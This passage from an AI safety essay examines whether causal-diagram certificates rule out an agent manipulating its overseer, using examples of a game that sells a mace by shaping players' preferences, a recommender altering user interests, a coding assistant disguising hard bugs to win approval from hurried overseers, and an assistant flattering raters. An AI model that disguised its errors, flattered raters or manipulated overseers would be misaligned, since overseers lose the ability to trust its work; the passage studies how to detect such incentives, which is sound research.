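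Many deployed systems also adapt without retraining. A language model that changes its plan when a prompt describes new circumstances by itself meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. The developer therefore needs one diagram for the training process and another for the model, and a certificate for one doesn't carry over to the other. The same limit applies to MONA. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may pursue aims that this training doesn't encourage.

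Behaviour alone may not reveal which utility belongs in the second diagram. As Clark points out, measures of goal-directedness show that an objective fits a system's behaviour, not that the system has that objective. If the assistant always repairs bugs during training, its behaviour fits both the goal of passing tests and the goal of getting programs released. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* could distinguish these goals by changing what leads to a release and seeing whether the assistant adapts, but only if the experimenter included releases as a variable.

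Some parts of the certificate hold even if the agent is not a perfect optimiser. The soundness theorem of Ward and colleagues rules out an intention to influence the overseer under any policy, good or bad, as long as the utility is correct. Predictions about what an agent will do, however, require it to be fairly competent. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

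### Influence without a reason

Even if all three premises are true, the agent may still influence its overseer. The conclusion rules out one reason for doing so, but not influence as a side effect. In SmartVault, for example, the AI leaves a human to guess, although it gains nothing from the guess.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that the problem goes beyond accidental side effects. They criticise a design from Carey and colleagues that, like the recommender above, predicts a person's choices as though the agent had not changed that person's opinions. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent to sell items. The opponent uses either an ordinary longsword or an expensive, flashy mace. The player knows that the two weapons are equally good. Losing to the mace makes the player overrate it, but also teaches the player how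 to use one.

The designers want to remove the incentive to change how the player ranks the weapons. The algorithm therefore has to predict what the player would buy after seeing the opponent's weapon if the ranking had stayed the same. The table uses invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace.

| | Opponent has a longsword | Opponent has a mace |
|---|---|---|
| What the player learns to use | Longsword | Mace |
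| Player's new ranking | Equal | Mace is better |
| Actual sale | 5 | 20 |
| Predicted sale with the original ranking, if rankings explain purchases | 5 | 5 |
| Predicted sale with the original ranking, if knowledge explains purchases | 5 | 20 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly, because players who learn about the mace always overrate it. An algorithm that adopts the first explanation has no incentive to favor the mace, but one that adopts the second keeps choosing opponents with maces and changes players' rankings exactly as before. More varied data might not help much, because the rare player who learns about the mace without overrating it may be unusual in other ways. If that player is an artist who buys the mace for its looks, for example, the algorithm would base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

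An overseer's trust in an assistant and their knowledge of its work can be linked in the same way. If working with the assistant always increases both, a developer who tries to hold trust fixed may find that knowledge acts as a proxy for it in the predictions.

A commenter writing on behalf of the researchers who developed the concept accepted that the lack of an incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically related. The commenter defended the concept as a way to identify instrumental goals. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to its name to distinguish such goals from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The reply to him was that there might indeed be "some interesting subtleties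 lurking there".

Another commenter, who wrote the paper *Counterfactual Planning*, gave an example in which removing the path does help. A website suggests five posts one after another, and the user leaves after declining any of them. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so interested in pandas that they click on all the others. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. An agent that ignores the change in the user's interests expects 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it chooses the cat posts.

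The commenter still preferred to say that the method "suppresses" the incentive instead of removing it. If every available post changes people's opinions, the agent will change them whatever it chooses. The diagram still shows this risk as an arrow from the agent's decision to the user's opinions. A complete diagram without any path from the decision to the overseer would also rule out side effects, but the overseer could then learn nothing from the agent's work.

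### Checking the diagram or checking the policy

One can check a single policy in one fully specified game, as shielding does for deception, instead of relying on a certificate based on the diagram. Carey and colleagues' definition of an incentive also applies to one fully specified model, whereas their path criterion covers every model with the same arrows.

| | Missing path in the diagram | Check of one policy |
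|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs to know | The arrows and the right utility | The policy and the whole game, including all functions and probabilities |
| What a pass covers | Every policy and every model with those arrows | That policy in that game |
| What a failure means | An incentive is possible | The policy meets the definition being tested |
| Can an agent that honestly persuades its overseer pass? | No | Yes |

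Checking the policy can separate an honest explanation from a disguised bug, but a small error in the numbers can change the result. Suppose disguising a hard bug reduces the coding assistant's reward by 0.5, while approval still adds 1. The developer compares disguising every hard bug with always repairing, which earns 0.80. If 40% of overseers are hurried, disguising earns 0.78. It then has no advantage over repairing that an intended outcome could explain, so under the formal definition the assistant intends nothing and passes. If 60% are hurried, disguising earns 0.82, so the assistant intends to win approval for broken programs and fails. A developer who estimated 40% when the true figure was 60% would therefore pass a policy that should fail.

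A certificate based on the diagram avoids the risk of getting such a number wrong, but it is unavailable here because the assistant's reward depends on the overseer. A developer can still combine the two approaches by using the diagram to find the paths through the overseer, then concentrating the more demanding checks on them. A fully specified game also lets the developer calculate side effects directly, whether or not the assistant intends them, for example by counting the broken programs the overseer approves.

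### The case for conditional proofs

A certificate that depends on premises can still be useful if it helps readers find the premise most likely to fail. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) defends the diagrams partly on the grounds that drawing several proposals for safe AI in the same notation reveals their background assumptions and makes them easier to compare. Farquhar and colleagues also use diagrams to show how path-specific objectives and related methods depend on assumptions.

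The recommender error supports this defence to some extent. Kenton and colleagues found the error by asking how the click predictions arose, and their answer gives designers a specific condition to test. The defence is weaker if a designer stops investigating once the path is found to be missing, because nothing in the original diagram indicated that the source of the predictions mattered.

A developer could run the test on the assistant that gives compliments by training two versions of it. The first would use a reward model fitted to ratings of complete answers. For the second, the reward model would still receive the complete answers, but raters would see them with the compliments removed, so compliments would not affect its scores. If only the first version gave compliments, its policy would depend on how compliments affect raters, despite the missing path in its diagram.

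The developer would learn from such a result which part of the process to change. If the two assistants behaved alike, that would be evidence against a hidden dependence on compliments, but not against a hidden dependence on confident language, selective evidence or any other influence the experiment left unchanged.
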